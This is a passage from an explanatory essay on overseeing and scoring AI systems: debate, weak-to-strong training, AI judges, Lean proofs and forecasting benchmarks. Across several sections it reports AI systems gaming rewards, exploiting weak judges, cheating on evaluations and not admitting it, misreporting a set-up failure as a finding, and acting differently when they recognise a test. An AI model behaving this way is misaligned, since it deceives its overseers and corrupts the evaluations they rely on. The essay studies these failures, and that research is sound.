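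The results for AI judges are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to a range of models:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

*Judges without a planted belief. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.*

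Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to help them. Gemma, a small open model, had the most room to improve but scored slightly below chance. This is a bad sign for plans to have a small, trusted model supervise a large one. However, AI judges can do better than people. In the COVID-19 study, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

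*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It used coding and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no effect in two pairings, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the criticism.

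A single critique, with no further rounds of argument, gave most of the benefit and used fewer resources. Before using debate, people can therefore test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the arguments it receives. The first test requires questions with known answers.

Most of these experiments told a model which side to argue, but the original hypothesis is about systems trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained the debaters. In one, training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training produced less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

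### Persuasion without an opponent

Debate would be risky if AI systems could persuade people of anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

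Most of the AI system's advantage over the experts seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence against trusting an AI system's answer because its argument feels convincing, but much weaker evidence against debate. They measured how far a persuader moved people's opinions, whether toward the truth or away from it. In a debate, a second system argues the other side. If the two are equally persuasive, the result depends on which answer is easier to defend, which the experiments didn't test.

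Their results are a reason not to use a human expert as the AI system's opponent, since the human would probably lose even when right. They also support limiting the length of each turn, as Carro and colleagues did by allowing 100 words. A limit prevents either side from winning just by saying more, but it also restricts how much evidence an honest debater can present.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

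Another approach, which doesn't use arguments, is for people to train a strong model on their own imperfect answers and hope that it learns the task without learning their mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers, then train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers. They also train another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the ceiling, the best result the student could have reached.

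The main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

recovered gap = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the recovered gap is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only imitated its teacher would also get 60% right, so its recovered gap would be 0.

By the same measure, the hybrid weather model that learned from SPEEDY's imperfect estimates recovered about 0.5 of the gap high in the atmosphere.

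A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a good deal from its earlier training, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to perform. The teacher's random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent mistakes don't. If a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and always takes sarcastic praise literally, the student may learn to label sarcastic praise as positive, even if it understands sarcasm.

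Burns and colleagues tried to counter this by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions. With this addition, a GPT-4 student whose teacher was about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The extra confidence helps when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, but it can reinforce the student's errors.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) treats a stronger student's tendency to fit its weaker teacher's errors as a central problem, and identifies label and question quality as the main factors in reducing it.

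*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the student with a simpler alternative, training the strong model directly on the few correct answers available. It divides the directly trained model's error by the student's error. In the example, the student is wrong 28% of the time. If direct training gave an error of 25%, the ratio would be 25/28, or 0.89. A ratio below 1 means that direct training would have been more accurate and used fewer resources. A method can therefore recover 0.6 of the gap and still be worse than direct training.

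The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. A small model's mistakes may differ from people's. Because a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, it may predict and reproduce human errors especially easily. Researchers can measure the recovered gap only where they know the correct answers, because they need those answers to score the student and to train the ceiling model.

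### When AI systems grade each other

People can't read everything AI systems produce, so developers often use other AI systems as judges to compare models and to supply rewards during training. However, these judges may share blind spots with the systems they grade, as AI weather models trained on the same archive seem to share them with each other.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to language models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. The algebra of agreement predicts the first finding, because a judge that shares an error counts it as correct. The second suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve, since people will rely more on AI judges as errors become harder for humans to spot.

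AI judges may favour their own output. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more biased.

A model that prefers its own answer might be right, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to call the preference a bias. The research group Epoch AI uses the standard it expects of its own employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met that standard. If the models had graded their own work, a bias toward it might have hidden these failures.

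In an earlier Epoch test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could see that the set-up was at fault, but an AI reviewer prone to the same mistake might have accepted the finding.

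Adding judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of AI judges and told some members to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

The make-up of the panel mattered more. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time during discussion, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, with varied invented backgrounds, correct minorities switched 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The backgrounds varied along with the models, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If Goel and colleagues are right that capable models increasingly make the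 same mistakes, varied panels will also become harder to assemble.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Some answers come with a certificate that even a very weak judge can check. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program that couldn't have found the proof can then check every step. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, because the program checks only whether the steps follow the rules, not whether the theorem is plausible.

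Irving and colleagues imagined two systems debating a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge had never seen. The debaters would narrow their dispute to a single inference, but the judge might not understand even that step. If the proof is formal, a proof checker examines every inference, so nobody has to choose which one to examine.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture, now a theorem, concerns how closely any efficient program can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so people can accept the result without trusting the system that found it.

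People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they don't include negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem about differences and receive a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend. Also, if a definition mistakenly describes objects that can't exist, every claim about those objects is technically true and easy to prove.

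Reviewers of the Unique Games proof therefore have to compare its formal definitions with the published ones and make sure the file doesn't assume anything it was supposed to prove. This takes expertise but is far less work than checking the whole argument.

Computer programs sometimes come with a weaker certificate, a set of tests they pass. The tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

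Most forecasts have no certificate of either kind. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but whether it will rain in Lisbon in ten days depends on the atmosphere. A proof could in principle show that a weather program solves its equations accurately, but not that the equations match the atmosphere or that the program started from the right conditions.

Debate has a similar limit. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed, and a future event is like a hidden coin until it happens. Debaters can still expose bad reasons for a forecast, such as an arithmetic error or a misquoted record. But if one debater says there is a 30% chance of rain and the other says 40% because they weigh the same twenty pieces of weak evidence slightly differently, neither has made an error that the other can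 point to.

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that opponents could attack overconfident claims. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates would work. Outcomes can distinguish the two forecasters, but only slowly. If the true chance is always 30%, the expected gap between their average Brier scores reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent forecasts.

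## What changes when the predictor is a general AI system

A general AI system, usually a language model trained on a vast amount of text, can answer questions on almost any subject. Several companies now ask such systems for forecasts, such as how likely a business is to go public by March. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the answer the way meteorologists score a forecast of rain.

Scoring works well for weather partly because meteorologists can mostly rely on three conditions that may not hold for a language model. GraphCast's developers could keep its test year out of the training data, forecasting next month's weather is much like forecasting last month's, and publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather.

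### Training data that contains the answer

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often backtest, asking a model to predict events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. Developers of a weather model can leave the later years out of its training data. But a language model's training text may already describe the outcome, a problem researchers call leakage.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several less obvious kinds of leakage. Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been confirmed by 2025. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything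 about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had a similar flaw, and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date.

Questions written from old news reports have a different flaw. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that it happened. Even simple programs could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the set that included it.

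Search tools can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The search engine had probably ranked old pages by what people cared about later. A model's published training cutoff doesn't guarantee that its training data contains nothing newer, because developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, and later stages of training can add information from after that date.

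Even slight leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of 75%. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general formula:

share of the error removed = w(2 − w)

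Here w, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how far the leaked information moves the forecast toward the truth. To measure the effect directly, two copies of a language model were trained on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the test questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

Researchers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Four of the five still scored higher on the earlier questions, which made them seem to have leakage. The earlier questions were probably easier because a model has the most information about the period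 just before its cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date.

One proof shows that scores alone can't separate leakage from up-to-date knowledge, but that an outside reference can. For example, knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there suggests leakage. Another option is to compare the model with one that couldn't have seen the outcomes. These methods found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models, though they could have missed small amounts.

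Developers can also keep replacing the questions with ones dated after the models' training cutoffs. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest of 287 questions that its developers can regenerate for new dates.

### Live contests against human forecasters

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions follow templates and cover regularly updated figures such as share prices, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events.

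When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters were clearly better than every model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new forecasts in the fall of 2026.

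Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price, which already combines many people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines results for 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would therefore have been among the best entrants, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

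The forecasting platform Metaculus prevents this kind of copying in its own contest by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

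| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest results. The professionals' lead was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

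The spring result came from 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could be slightly better. General AI systems have roughly caught up with expert forecasters on these questions, but they don't have a lead like the one Google DeepMind's model has on hurricane tracks.

### From questions that get settled to questions people ask

A contest can use only questions that will soon have a clear answer. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. In an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from one database of armed conflicts. A government might instead want to know whether a new school policy will raise incomes in twenty years. As with engineers' spot checks,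 a success rate from a contest applies only to cases like those in the sample.

An AI system can be better at one kind of question than another even when both kinds get settled. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected in April 2026 that claims of AI parity relied on dataset questions alone. On market questions, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment has an interest in this result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the Forecasting Research Institute also thinks dataset questions may favour AI, because they reward looking up data and working out how often something usually happens. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July one ranked above them on market questions too. Progress on the easier-to-check questions therefore carried over to market questions after a delay.

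Metaculus found a similar difference in its spring contest. The bot team beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers, scoring 3.5, but scored −5.0 on multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence because there were only 21 numerical questions and 9 multiple-choice questions.

People can extend their trust in a system from one kind of question to another only if they have reason to think that the same abilities produce good answers to both. A three-month forecast and a five-year forecast of unemployment may both depend on finding a suitable historical average and adjusting it for current conditions. But a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet has no such average to adjust.

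People can also test whether trust carries over. They could set aside the known answers to some questions, such as five-year forecasts made in the past, use the system's record on shorter forecasts to predict its accuracy on the longer ones, and then check. If such predictions kept succeeding across subjects and time ranges, it would be reasonable to extend them somewhat further. For a language model, though, old five-year forecasts bring back the problem of leakage, and new ones take five years to check.

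In related experiments, Hase, Bansal and colleagues trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, such as university-level science (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, 2024). The models usually improved at least 70% as much as they would have from training on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a model to evaluate solutions to easier mathematics problems, then improved results on harder problems by using it to choose among solutions.

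These experiments are encouraging for someone who can check a system's work only on easy problems. But the hard questions still had known answers and were much like the easy ones. A question about the effects of a policy in twenty years depends on causes that may not show up at all in three months, so it differs from a question about Tesla's deliveries in more than difficulty. Consistency checks can still be used on such questions, but they can't detect false answers that are consistent with each other.

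### Forecasts that change the outcome

A hurricane forecast can empty a city, but it can't move the hurricane. Forecasts about people are different, because people may react to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They define a model's expected error as

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

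Here θ is the model, Z is an outcome, and D(θ) gives the probability of each outcome when people use that model's predictions. In weather forecasting, D(θ) is the same whichever model people use.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm. If a trusted AI system publishes a forecast of 20% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%.

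| Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 30% | 99% | 0.486 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.010 |

*Invented numbers. Lower scores are better.*

The 5% and 99% forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, because each matches the chance of failure that follows from publishing it. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performatively stable, since a developer who retrained the model on the results would have no reason to change it. But the 99% forecast gets a much better score, so a developer who rewarded only accuracy would reward the system for causing a bank run, and the system would have an excellent track record.

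Developers could also accidentally end up with a model that causes bank runs. If a model began by forecasting a 30% chance of failure for such banks, nearly all of them would fail, and retraining on those results would push its forecast up to 99%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if outcomes respond only weakly to predictions and the scoring formula meets certain conditions. In the bank example, raising the forecast from 19% to 21% causes a run, so outcomes respond too strongly for the proof to apply, and there are two stable forecasts.

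Most forecasts have too little influence to noticeably affect the outcomes they predict. When a forecast could have such an effect, testers can prevent it by keeping the forecast sealed until the outcome is known. However, the system's accuracy may change once people can see its forecasts and act on them. Testers could measure the difference by publishing a random half of the forecasts and comparing outcomes between the two halves. They should not do this with forecasts of bank failures, because publishing one could cause a bank run.

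### Tests that a model can recognise

A weather model processes a test date like any other date. Recent language models can often detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its conduct. They found such signs in 1.2% of samples from one group of conduct tests and 26.8% from another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. These figures cover only what the model wrote down, so it may have recognised more tests.

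Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving its decisions if the stated purpose was real and worsening them if it was false.

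Another model did change its behaviour when told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

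These studies are about conduct and don't show that models forecast less carefully when nobody is scoring them, but they do weaken the case for relying on a track record. A good record on questions that a model could recognise as tests may be weak evidence about its other answers. In a live contest, a question looks much the same whether or not anyone plans to score it. But a model can often recognise a question whose answer will never be known, and those are the questions on which people would most need to rely on its record.

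Developers can make tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. In these simulated conversations, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a conduct test in 0.007% of cases, close to the rate in real use.

The researchers then used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and compared the forecasts with what happened in real use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at those results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases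 where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't match real use closely enough.

### Learning the score instead of the truth

In "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking. Counting browser use as evidence of research would have inflated the scores for these answers.

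Weather models also learn to exploit their scores. Models trained on squared error learned to blur their forecasts, and a corrector that forced the water budget to close let one climate model's own predictions get worse. But a weather model can only output numbers, so its developers can work out fairly easily what the score rewards. A general AI system can also search the internet, write programs and change files, so it has many more ways to raise its score.

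The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching for existing solutions. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records of its published tests by hand and believe that no successful cheating affected the results. Checking by hand takes time and could become less reliable as models find subtler ways to cheat.

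Tests that score a system's forecasts against later events are much harder to game than tests that rely on a fixed set of answers or a judge's approval. If testers record the forecasts and wait, the system can't find the outcomes on the internet or in a file on the test computer, because they don't exist yet.

They can still reward gambling, however. Suppose a contest has many questions that depend on an election with two equally likely winners. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and gives every event 90%:

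| Forecaster | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler is much worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If some entrants bet on each candidate, a gambler will come first whoever wins. Honest probabilities still give the best expected Brier score, but a contest that rewards only first place encourages gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do the same. Even if none does so deliberately, a developer who picks the top system out of hundreds may be choosing the one whose overconfident guesses happened to be right.

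More questions about the same election wouldn't help, because they all depend on the same result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event decides most of the score. In the example, a forecaster who gambled on five such elections would have about a 3% chance of getting all five right.
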